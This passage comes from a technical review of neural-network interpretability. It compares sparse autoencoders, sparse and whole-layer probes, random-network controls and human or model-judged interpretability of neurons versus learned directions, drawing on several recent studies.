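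Groups recovered the large features with far fewer units, but a group can also be too big for its feature. With groups of eight, the dictionary reconstructed 91.6% of the variance of one-dimensional features, compared with 99.6% for single latents at the same L0. A second experiment used features of one to eight dimensions and groups of ten. The groups that matched one-dimensional features had an effective dimension of 7.1. Penalizing each group's dimension reduced this to 4.2, so these groups still read several directions unrelated to their feature.

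### Too few latents

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that a dictionary with fewer latents than there are features will represent some features well and ignore the rest only if the features are independent. They planted two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with a single latent. The latent learned the more frequent feature when the two occurred independently. When the second feature could occur only alongside the first, the latent's direction combined them, with about a quarter as much of the second as of the first.

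The latent mixes the two features because this lowers the reconstruction error. Suppose the latent fires with value 1 whenever the first feature is present, and the second feature accompanies the first one time in five. If the latent points only along the first feature, the squared error is 1 when the second feature is present and 0 when it is absent, an average of 0.2. Adding a fifth of the second feature's direction changes these errors to 0.64 and 0.04, an average of 0.16. Chanin and colleagues call this mixing "feature hedging".

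Looser correlations had similar effects. When the second feature was more common in the presence of the first, the latent mixed in some of the second feature if the sparsity penalty was weak. A strong penalty prevented this, because a mixed latent fires slightly more often. When the second feature was less common in the presence of the first, the latent mixed in a negative amount of it, and a stronger penalty didn't help. Adding a second latent solved the problem for both kinds of correlation.

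When one feature implies the other, an SAE with two latents still makes an error, but it switches from hedging to absorption. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues used this opposition in a test with one general feature and three specific ones. They trained a Matryoshka SAE, which must also reconstruct every input from its first few latents alone, and gave that extra task a weight of 0.25. The errors roughly cancelled, and the SAE learned nearly perfect latents. They add that one weight can't always balance the errors for every feature at once.

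### The wrong number of active latents

A dictionary with enough latents will also mix features if too few latents can be active together. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five perpendicular features, with two active on average. One feature was correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five perfectly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up part of the feature correlated with them.

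A larger test used 50 features, a true L0 of 11, and SAEs with L0s of 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the SAE learned the planted features. At 18, some latents were mixtures of features but many were still correct, whereas at 5 every latent was wrong. The direction in which L0 changed during training also mattered. An SAE that started at 20 and came down to 11 still found the right features, but many latents stayed wrong when L0 started at 2 and went up to 11.

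Researchers would not notice this mixing from the reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE from the true features and limited it to five active latents. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong features. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and at a low L0 such a plot would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. The main tests had fewer features than dimensions and kept the features perpendicular, so neither superposition nor a shortage of latents can have caused the mixing.

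### Too many latents

Extra latents allow a different error, in which one latent represents a combination of unrelated features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that each have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can represent each colour and each shape separately, with two latents active per input. A dictionary of nine can have a latent for every combination, such as "blue square", with only one active per input. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and equally strong, using one latent per combination cuts the L1 penalty by 29%, as an extra direction did on the ring. Anders and colleagues (2024), among others, had predicted that the sparsity penalty would favour such combinations even for independent features.

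The nine-latent dictionary is wrong only because the experimenter defined the data as having six features. If every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, these six features produce nine activation vectors. Nine planted combinations could produce exactly the same vectors, so no probe that reads only the activations could tell the two cases apart. A probe could distinguish them if colour and shape varied in strength independently, or if some inputs had a colour but no shape, because nine latents that fire one at a time could then no longer reconstruct every input. In planted data, whether a dictionary can find the "true" units therefore depends on how much the features vary separately.

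### Correct settings, missing features

In these small tests, an SAE with enough latents and the right L0 usually found the planted features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tried a harder case, with 3,200 features in random directions in a 100-dimensional space and about 20 active at a time. It tested four kinds of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

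When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs recovered almost none, though each explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latents across a batch of inputs so that the number can vary between inputs, only 3 of the 3,200 planted features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its fixed limit on latents per input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

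They then varied how often each feature appeared, from about one input in 16 to about one in 300,000. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

The unequal frequencies explain part of the gap between reconstruction and recovery. The most common 7–9% of the features account for 50–59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore miss most features and still represent most of the layer's activity. Unequal frequencies do not explain the first result, where every feature was equally common and three of the SAEs reconstructed two-thirds of the variance with the wrong directions.

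### Random networks and random dictionaries

If an SAE can reconstruct planted data without finding the planted features, its scores on a real network may be equally misleading. Nobody has a list of a real network's true features, so researchers use controls with part of the learning removed.

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and compared them with three controls. In the first, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, the encoder stayed at its random starting values. In the third, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

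The third control performed almost as well as the fully trained SAEs. It explained 79% of the variance, against their 85%. In another test, one language model described a latent and a second used the description to predict which texts activate it. These predictions were right 88% of the time for the control and 90% for the trained SAEs. The control did as well or better at editing facts, such as changing Paris's country to Japan without changing the language its people speak.

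This control is only partly random. If a latent's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point, training can still give it a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a latent could line up with a real feature far better than chance and still meet the condition.

The fully random decoder is a stricter control. It matched the trained SAE's 70% accuracy when a classifier had to detect a concept from a single latent, but it explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57–0.62 on editing, against 0.72–0.74 for the trained SAE. High accuracy from one latent is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's features, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with almost any concept. Editing and reconstruction scores are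 higher for learned directions than for random ones, but the random decoder still achieves most of the trained score on both, so a score means little unless it is compared with the control's.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, instead compared trained networks with randomized ones. They used Pythia, a public family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained ordinary SAEs on both versions and scored how well a language model's descriptions of the latents predicted when they fired. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest. When Heap and colleagues fed the trained network fresh noise in place of each word's embedding,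 the scores fell almost to chance.

The comparison with noise suggests that the SAEs trained on random networks found features of the text that the networks had not learned. A random network still turns the same token into a similar vector each time, so a latent can learn to fire on one word and be described accurately. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained network, but in the random networks most latents still fired on only one or a few tokens.

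### How closely planted data resemble real activations

Planted data lack many of the properties that could make real activations easier or harder to read. Korznikov and colleagues planted independent features and argue that correlations would only make recovery harder. The hedging experiments support this claim, but Korznikov and colleagues' test may be unusually hard in another way.

When 20 features of strength 1 are active in random directions in 100 dimensions, their combined projection onto the direction of an absent feature has a typical size of √(20/100), or 0.45. It exceeds 1, the reading for an active feature, about 1% of the time. With nearly 3,200 absent features, that gives around 40 false readings per input, twice the number of active features. If 200 features were active in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the typical interference would be 0.29, and it would exceed 1 about once in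 3,000 readings. This comparison is rough, because real features don't necessarily point in random directions and nobody knows how many are active, but it does mean that a recovery rate of 7–9% can't be assumed to hold for a language model.

A better use of planted data is to derive predictions and test them on real networks. If hedging occurs in SAEs trained on language models, adding latents to a trained SAE should remove the new latents' features from the old latents. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to SAEs on Gemma 2 and measured how far the old latents' directions shifted along the new ones, compared with random directions. The shifts were large in SAEs with up to about 4,000 latents and smaller in wider SAEs, but were still present at 65,536 latents. They also added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and it came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old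 latent whose direction lost the most along the new latent's direction had been firing on the HTML attribute that introduces such links.

When latents mix the same features, their directions become more alike, and in the planted data the average absolute cosine between latents was lowest at the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked for the same pattern in SAEs on two language models. In Llama 3.2 1B the average had a clear minimum, as in the planted data. In one layer of Gemma 2 it rose steeply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range above that. In both models the steep rise began as L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers trained on a few latents performed best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so by this measure they probably mix features.

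The flat stretch may mean that a language model has no single correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared L0s of 200 and 750 on another layer of Gemma 2. At 750, most projections of the inputs onto the latents' directions were closer to zero, as expected from purer latents, but a separate group had much larger values. They suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, lost much less accuracy at a high L0 than BatchTopK SAEs, which apply one threshold to all latents.

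## Decoding studies: how many neurons must be read, and how flexibly

Researchers can label the inputs to a trained language model, although they cannot check the model against planted features. For example, they can mark which texts are in French, record a layer's activation vector for each text, and train a classifier probe to predict the label from the vectors. If the probe does well on texts outside its training set, the layer contains information about the label.

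A linear classifier probe computes a weighted sum of the neurons' activations and compares it with a threshold. A k-sparse probe has at most k nonzero weights, so it reads at most k neurons. Researchers train such probes for a range of k and plot accuracy against k. Accuracy rises quickly at small k if a few neurons are enough to decode the feature, and slowly if the feature is spread across many neurons.

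### What the curve measures

Suppose a feature is present in half of all inputs and raises each of 64 neurons by a/8. Each neuron also has independent noise with standard deviation σ, and a/σ = 4, so the feature raises each neuron by half a standard deviation. Adding up k neurons gives a total shift of ka/8, while the noise grows only to √k σ because independent errors partly cancel. With the threshold halfway between the two averages, the accuracy is

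Φ(√k/4),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. Reading one neuron gives an accuracy of 60%, 16 neurons give 84%, and all 64 give 98%. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time would find 64 poor detectors and might conclude that the layer barely represents the feature.

If the feature instead raised a single neuron by a, reading that neuron alone would give 98% accuracy. The two codes are equally strong, since a shift of a/8 in each of 64 neurons is a vector of length a. Both occupy one dimension, and a probe that projects onto the direction (1/8, 1/8, …, 1/8) reads the spread-out code with 98% accuracy. The curve therefore measures how many neurons a feature occupies, which can be 64 even when the feature lies along a single direction.

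It can also underestimate that number. If the noise in every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.1, accuracy is still 60% for one neuron but rises only to 74% for 16 and 77% for 64. All 64 neurons carry the feature equally, but the curve nearly levels off at 16 because the remaining neurons add mostly redundant information.

Researchers also have to choose which k neurons to read, and the number of possible choices grows quickly with k. A layer of 2,048 neurons has about 2.1 million pairs and 1.4 billion triples. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used an exact search for small k. For larger k, they trained a classifier on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer neurons each time.

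### One neuron, several or a thousand

Gurnee and colleagues applied these probes to MLP neurons in seven Pythia models, testing over 100 features in ten categories, including parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people. The models are small by current standards, but the study is a useful catalogue of how differently features can spread across neurons.

The researchers found individual neurons that each appeared to respond to only one feature, such as French text, code in the programming language Go, or US patent documents. They located these neurons by averaging activations over each passage, then checked individual tokens. One neuron responded to the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. The researchers considered these neurons monosemantic but stressed that this is extremely hard to prove, since a neuron may also respond to something too rare to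 appear in a sample.

Detecting compound words such as "social security" required several neurons, although one seemed to be enough in a first test because the negative examples were easy. The classifier had to distinguish each compound from phrases that contained only one of its two words, and many single neurons did this almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons fired for many unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three of them separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

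Compound words are well suited to superposition because only one can end at any token. As with the triangle, features that never occur together can share neurons without cancelling each other out.

At the other extreme, a probe for false statements kept improving as it read more neurons, up to about 1,024, where it reached 90% accuracy in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues thought the probe was picking up signs of confusion that accompany an unexpected statement, and doubted that they had found a "falsehood" feature spread over many neurons. A slow rise in accuracy can therefore come from one widely spread feature or from many weak clues, each with its own neurons.

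Even a rise in probe accuracy over a few neurons is ambiguous. The researchers found separate neurons for several sports, and a probe for "athlete" would need all of them. Checking whether the neurons fire on different people can detect this case, but it fails for a combination such as "living female soccer player". A network could represent that combination with three neurons that fire together, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. Poor accuracy at k = 1 and high accuracy at k = 3 would then not show whether the network uses superposition.

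A single neuron's errors can help compare its scale with the label's. If it fires on nearly all positive examples but also on many others, it may represent something broader than the label, or several unrelated things. If it fires almost only on positive examples but misses many of them, it may represent something narrower. In the largest model, one neuron fired on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions, while another fired on most verbs but never on passive ones.

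On average, larger models used fewer neurons per feature, especially for programming languages and facts, but the number changed little for parts of speech and compound words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model may also divide one broad feature among several neurons. For example, instead of a single neuron for words in capitals, it could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for "capitals" would then need more neurons in the larger model.

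### Does a better dictionary make a better classifier?

Reading more neurons can lower accuracy when labels are scarce. Suppose only 64 of a layer's 3,584 neurons carry the feature from the example above, and a researcher estimates the feature's direction by subtracting the average vector of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. With 72 examples of each kind, the estimate for each neuron has an error of about σ/6. If the researcher knows which 64 neurons to read, these errors hardly matter and accuracy is 97%. Reading the whole layer lowers accuracy to 77% because the errors in the 3,520 irrelevant neurons add up. With 512 examples of each kind, accuracy for the whole layer recovers to 93%.

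If a few SAE latents match the feature, a classifier that reads only those should need fewer labels than one that reads the whole layer. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a text is spam. The probes read one layer of Gemma-2-9B, whose activation vectors have 3,584 coordinates, at the last token of each text. The SAE probes used dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents, and read the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

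The alternatives to SAE probes were five kinds of classifier that read the activation vector directly, ranging from logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) to a small neural network. For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They ran this procedure with and without SAE probes among the options. Choosing the method on validation data avoids a common bias, since anyone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will find some wins by luck.

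With up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers then tried conditions in which SAEs should have had more of an advantage. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. The same pattern held for Llama 3.1 8B.

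Performance rose with k, the number of latents the probe reads, on almost every task. Probes also did better on SAEs with a higher L0, but dictionary width made little difference. The effect of L0 fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence that many public SAEs activate too few latents and therefore mix features. The effect of k suggests that one latent seldom covers everything a human label refers to.

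One latent identified the English phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, where AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The latent was too narrow, which was not apparent from its accuracy in English. Logistic regression on the whole layer was generally more robust to such changes in the data.

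In another case, reading only one latent was an advantage. This latent fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known dataset labelled as grammatical. About a quarter of the dataset's labels were wrong, according to a majority vote of three language models. On those mislabelled examples, the single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which beat logistic regression on the whole layer. The more flexible classifiers probably learned some of the labelling errors, while a single latent had little capacity to fit them. Logistic regression could still show that the labels were faulty, since many of the sentences it classified as ungrammatical, contrary to their labels, were indeed ungrammatical.

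The choice of tokens also affected the comparison. SAE probes that read only the last token beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. That rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the ordinary probes a comparable ability, a learned weighting of the tokens, and let both kinds of probe use either one token or many. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing a probe that read the whole text with one that read a single token.

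Current SAEs are not especially useful for classification, but the results are weaker evidence about whether their latents match features. A whole-layer classifier can use all 3,584 coordinates, which carry information the SAE fails to reconstruct. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a dictionary of the network's true features might give only a mild advantage.

### One direction for each concept

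A fairer comparison holds the size of the probe fixed. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that each use one direction per concept, so an SAE had to rely on a single latent. The study tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models (2 billion and 9 billion parameters) and sampled 500 concepts for each layer. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 texts, half of which contained it. The test set included harder negative examples that used related words in a different sense. A text's score was the highest reading on any of its tokens.

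One of the supervised methods, difference-in-means (the subtraction of averages in the example above), was among the best at detecting concepts, and SAEs were not competitive. Both read the whole layer through one direction, so the number of dimensions can't explain the gap. Difference-in-means was computed from labelled examples of the target concept, whereas the SAE learned its directions without labels.

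Inaccurate labels may also have hurt the SAE's results. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from language models' descriptions of the latents, and these descriptions can be wrong. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, a language model described one latent as "names of researchers and scientific authors", but the latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989. A test based on that description would have given the latent a low score, even though it detected something else very well.

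Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced such descriptions with labels from data. They treated each latent as a classifier that predicts a label if the latent fires on more than a certain share of a post's tokens, and matched latents to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept only latents that also scored well on a measure of their effect on the model's output. With these latents, SAEs came close to a standard fine-tuning method on AxBench's other task, making a model write about a concept, but still trailed a simple prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen did not retest concept detection, so AxBench's result there still stands, but their work shows how much an SAE's score can depend on which latent a researcher picks.

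### The case for reading the whole layer

Results like these support reading a layer as a whole. A probe that uses the full activation vector includes every neuron in the layer that carries the feature, and it requires no theory of how the network divides up its activity. Zou and colleagues introduced one such method, linear artificial tomography, in 2023. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the method pairs activation vectors at random, scales the difference within each pair to length one, and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It then uses that direction to detect the concept or to change the model's output.

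However, a whole-layer probe's accuracy does not show how the layer organizes the information. The probe scores 98% both for the feature spread over 64 neurons and for the one confined to a single neuron. Similarly, a whole-layer probe for "athlete" could succeed whether the network has one feature for athletes or a separate one for each sport. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that a classifier on the whole layer yields only one coarse feature, while a set of latents can separate several independent ones.

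A classifier may also track something other than its label. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, one latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues then ran a whole-layer classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it, too, responded most strongly to punctuation. Researchers can therefore find such shortcuts with a coarse probe as well, if they examine what it responds to in addition to its accuracy.

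### When the classifier does the work

A flexible enough classifier can learn a task from almost any input. As an extreme case, Gurnee and colleagues describe using GPT-3 as the classifier and giving it only the word embeddings. It could detect almost any property of the text, whether or not the network under study represents that property.

Even a linear classifier can construct a feature. Suppose a network represents "red" and "triangle" along two directions, each with value 0 or 1. A classifier that adds the two values and applies a threshold of 1.5 detects red triangles perfectly, even if the network never combines the two features.

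A classifier that is too simple causes the opposite error. Gurnee and colleagues describe a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could at first read the state of the board only with non-linear classifiers, which suggested that the network stored it in a non-linear form. Later work showed that a linear classifier was enough if the labels distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's, instead of black from white. Whether a piece is black depends on both whose it is and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum of those two facts can't express that. The non-linear classifiers had been computing each piece's color from the network's feature for whose piece it was.

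Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a classifier can learn by itself. A control task keeps the activation vectors but replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones, for example by giving each word a random category that stays the same wherever the word appears. The network cannot have learned these categories, so a classifier that predicts them must have memorized each word's category. A probe's score of 95% on parts of speech would be weak evidence about the network if the probe also scored 90% on random categories, but much stronger evidence if its score on them were close to chance.

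Testing on new texts still requires this control. A linear classifier with 3,584 weights can usually fit any labelling of 1,024 vectors. A separate test set shows whether it has memorized particular texts, but the same words appear in the training and test sets, so a classifier that has memorized words can still do well.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a k-sparse probe is less prone to this problem because a classifier with few weights can't memorize much. But searching for the best neurons restores some of the flexibility. If 2,048 neurons switched on and off at random, about two of them would match the labels of ten examples exactly. Large dictionaries contain even more candidates, which helps explain why Korznikov and colleagues' random SAE directions could match trained ones when a classifier read a single latent.

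### Information that the network does not use

Control tasks test whether the information was already in the layer rather than supplied by the classifier, but they do not test whether the network uses it. In the 64-neuron example, suppose the next layer only computes differences between pairs of these neurons. The feature raises both neurons in a pair by the same amount, so it cancels out. A classifier would still read the feature with 98% accuracy, but the feature would have no effect on the output through that layer.

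Hu and colleagues cite two 2021 studies that found evidence of such a gap in language models. Ravichander and colleagues showed that models can encode linguistic properties their training task does not require. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy for a property does not necessarily reflect how much the property matters to the model's behaviour.

Gurnee and colleagues got mixed results when they set neurons to zero. In the smallest model, removing a single French neuron increased prediction error on French text by an average of 8% but barely changed it on text in other languages. In the largest model, the increase on French text was only 0.2%. Removing neurons that indicated people's gender or occupation barely affected the models' ability to answer questions about those facts. These neurons may merely respond to a fact that the model has computed elsewhere, or other neurons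 may do the same job, and accuracy at k = 1 does not show which.

Neuroscientists have encountered both problems in the brain. In their 2013 study of the prefrontal cortex, Rigotti and colleagues could still decode task variables without the selective neurons. A distributed code would explain this result. In the 64-neuron example, removing any 16 neurons lowers the accuracy only from 98% to 96%. Decoding from the remaining neurons shows that they also carry the information, but it does not show which neurons the brain relies on.

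In 2018, Grootswagers and colleagues decoded the category of an object from large parts of the human visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorized what they saw. A probe matched to the signal that can be decoded most accurately might therefore read a region that contributes little to the decision.

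## Human judgements of neurons and learned directions

A decoding study starts with a label and searches for units that predict it. Researchers can also start with a unit, show people the inputs that activate it most strongly, and ask whether those inputs have anything in common. This lets researchers compare neurons with other directions without first choosing which features to look for.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* (2023) traces the hypothesis that single neurons encode meaningful features to the single neuron doctrine, one of the oldest ideas in neuroscience. It also claims that some other directions in activation space are easier to interpret than neurons. If that is generally true, single neurons may be the wrong scale at which to probe for many features.

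### Matching images to a unit

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with learned directions in three online experiments with 481 participants. The neurons and directions came from two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated one neuron or direction, nine that activated it weakly, and two new images. The participant picked the new image that seemed to belong with the nine strongly activating images, so guessing would be right half the time.

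The researchers derived one learned direction from each neuron. They took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and used non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows only sums of positive amounts, to look for ten directions that could rebuild the layer's activations on those images. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. A random choice could have picked a direction that captured only noise, and choosing by effect on the network's output would have favoured the directions over the neurons, which the researchers had not chosen that way.

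The first version of the study, from 2024, tested 80 neurons in ResNet50. Colin and colleagues recruited 560 people and analysed the answers of 393, excluding those who failed practice trials or attention checks. The table gives the share of correct answers in that version.

| Images shown | Neurons | Learned directions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 |
| Photographs with similar objects in both sets | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 |
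| Photographs combined with synthetic images of the feature | 74.1% | 80.0% | 5.9 |

All three gaps were statistically significant, the first only narrowly (p = 0.04). Guessing makes the gaps look smaller than they are. If participants guessed whenever they failed to recognise a pattern, then in the first experiment they recognised it on 58% of the trials with neurons and 67% of the trials with learned directions, and in the second on 52% and 70%.

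The second experiment tried to remove a shortcut. When the strongly activating images show fish and the weakly activating ones show dogs, a participant can pick the new fish without noticing what about fish activates the unit. Colin and colleagues therefore looked for weakly activating images with the same object labels as the strongly activating ones, or at least from the same broader category. Accuracy for neurons in the deepest part of the network then fell sharply, although the overall gap was not significantly larger than in the first experiment. The researchers think they removed the shortcut only partly.

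In all three experiments, the advantage of the learned directions grew with depth. The 2026 version reports the same pattern and also compares the two networks. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16 when people judged learned directions, but this difference did not appear when they judged neurons. Colin and colleagues attribute this to ResNet50's representations being less aligned with its neurons and "potentially" in superposition. A probe of the wrong size can therefore affect comparisons between networks as well as judgements of a single network.

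Participants can do well on this task even when a neuron is polysemantic. If a neuron responds equally often to five unrelated patterns, the chance that at least one of nine reference images shows the same pattern as the new image is 1 − (4/5)⁹, or 87%. A participant who looks for the closest match can answer most trials correctly without finding anything that all nine images share. This may partly explain why neurons scored as high as 79%.

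### Principal components in AlexNet

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an early image classifier. A layer's first principal component is the direction along which its activation vectors vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

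Twenty-two participants saw two visualisations of each unit. One showed points along the unit's direction in order, and the other showed them shuffled. Participants had to pick the one that changed coherently from left to right, so the task tested more than the unit's strongest activations. In every layer, they did better on average with principal components than with neurons, and the gap was widest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

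Dey and colleagues also measured completeness, meaning how much of a layer's activity a set of units accounts for. In the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, 42 principal components explained 80% of the variance, while it took 2,782 neurons to explain the same share. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components also reduced the network's accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons.

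The first of these comparisons could not have favoured the neurons, because by definition no set of 42 perpendicular directions explains more variance than the first 42 principal components. The size of the gap is still informative, because a layer with most of its variance in a few neurons would have given similar counts for neurons and components. The removal test is also biased towards components, though less so, because removing a top component takes out more of the layer's activity than removing a top neuron.

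Principal components also can't separate features in superposition. In the triangle example, two neurons store three features, but the layer has only two principal components. If the three features are equally common and never occur together, the activations vary equally in every direction, and the components can be any perpendicular pair. At most one of them can line up with a feature. The AlexNet results therefore support the claim that neurons are a poor unit for that network more strongly than the claim that principal components are the right one.

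### Language models as judges

An SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to judge, so researchers use automated interpretability, as Heap and colleagues did with trained and random networks. A language model explains what the texts that activate a unit have in common, and the unit scores well if the explanation predicts its activations on new texts. The explanation corresponds to the nine reference images, and the prediction to the participant's choice. However, a person can match images without being able to say what they have in common, whereas the automated score also depends on how well the explanation puts it into words.

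In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet. A larger model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote the explanations and made the predictions for 100 random latents and 100 random MLP neurons. The latents scored significantly higher on average. Opus also rated how well the activating texts fitted each explanation, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match, and the latents again scored higher. The researchers examined 50 latents and 50 neurons themselves and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

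For 82% of the latents tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so most were not simply copies of neurons. However, the SAE was applied to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, while the neurons belonged to MLP layers. MLP neurons were a more sensible comparison than the residual stream's coordinates, which have no special meaning. But because the two kinds of unit came from different parts of the network, the result does not isolate the effect of the unit's size.

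### What the strongest activations leave out

In the image-matching task, the strongly activating reference images came from the top 150 of 50,000, or 0.3%. A unit can look coherent in that range and respond to something else at lower activations. Templeton and colleagues describe a latent whose strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while some of its weaker ones were on other bridges and tourist attractions. Another latent responded strongly to trains, tunnels and ferries, and weakly to mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through. The model might use activation strength to represent its confidence or how typical an example is. The weak activations could also come from interference between features or from errors in the SAE.

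Templeton and colleagues are not very worried about this, because the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. But Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest range of activation accounts for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different from those behind the highest ones.

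Both claims can be true of the same unit. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on one input in a thousand and 2 on one input in ten, and its effect is proportional to its activation. Each rare input then has five times the effect of a common one, but the common inputs together produce 95% of the total effect. An explanation based on the top activations would describe the neuron's largest individual effects but miss most of its total effect.

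Top activations also can't show whether an explanation is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that the usual rating task checks whether strongly activating inputs fit the explanation, but not whether other inputs that fit it also activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron fires equally on the 50 images of beagles in a set of 50,000, and on nothing else. The explanation "dog" fits all 50. But if 6,000 of the images show dogs, the correlation between "dog" and the neuron's activation over the whole set is 0.09, compared with 1 for "beagle".

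Correlation is therefore a better measure, but it needs labels for every kind of input, and human raters make mistakes. In a small test on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk, Oikarinen and colleagues found that raters were wrong about 13% of the time. In the beagle example, one rater per image would correctly label about 44 images as beagles and wrongly label about 6,500 others as beagles. Even the perfect explanation would then have a correlation of only 0.07, slightly lower than that of "dog" with correct labels.

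Having three raters label every image in a dataset would cost about $600 for one explanation of one neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost by mostly choosing images that activate the neuron and that a cheap image model scores as likely to fit the explanation, then weighting the answers to correct for this choice. They also combined the raters' votes with a prior estimate of how likely the concept is to appear. If that estimate is 1%, three votes in favour raise the probability to only 75%, whereas taking the majority vote would mean treating the label as certain. Together, the two methods cut the cost by a factor of about 150.

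They then compared several ways of explaining neurons in two vision models. Oikarinen and Weng's method, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", gave the best results overall. Describing a neuron with a single phrase may therefore make it seem less coherent than it is. A longer description can cover the features that a polysemantic neuron mixes, but it does not separate them.

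### Narrow units

A unit may also look coherent because it responds to very little. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fires on misspelt variable names, division by zero, writing to invalid memory and other errors in code. It fired on the same misspelling in three programming languages but not in ordinary English. If a separate latent for each of the first three kinds of error replaced it, each latent's examples would look more alike and be easier to explain. But the network may use "error in code" as a single feature, in which case a coherence score would favour a dictionary that is too fine.

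Templeton and colleagues compared the SAE's latents with neurons, but not with units that fired equally rarely. Fewer than 300 of the 1,048,576 latents were active on an average token, so the average latent fired on less than one token in 3,500. One could match the firing rates by raising each neuron's threshold until it fired as rarely as a latent, then scoring both again.

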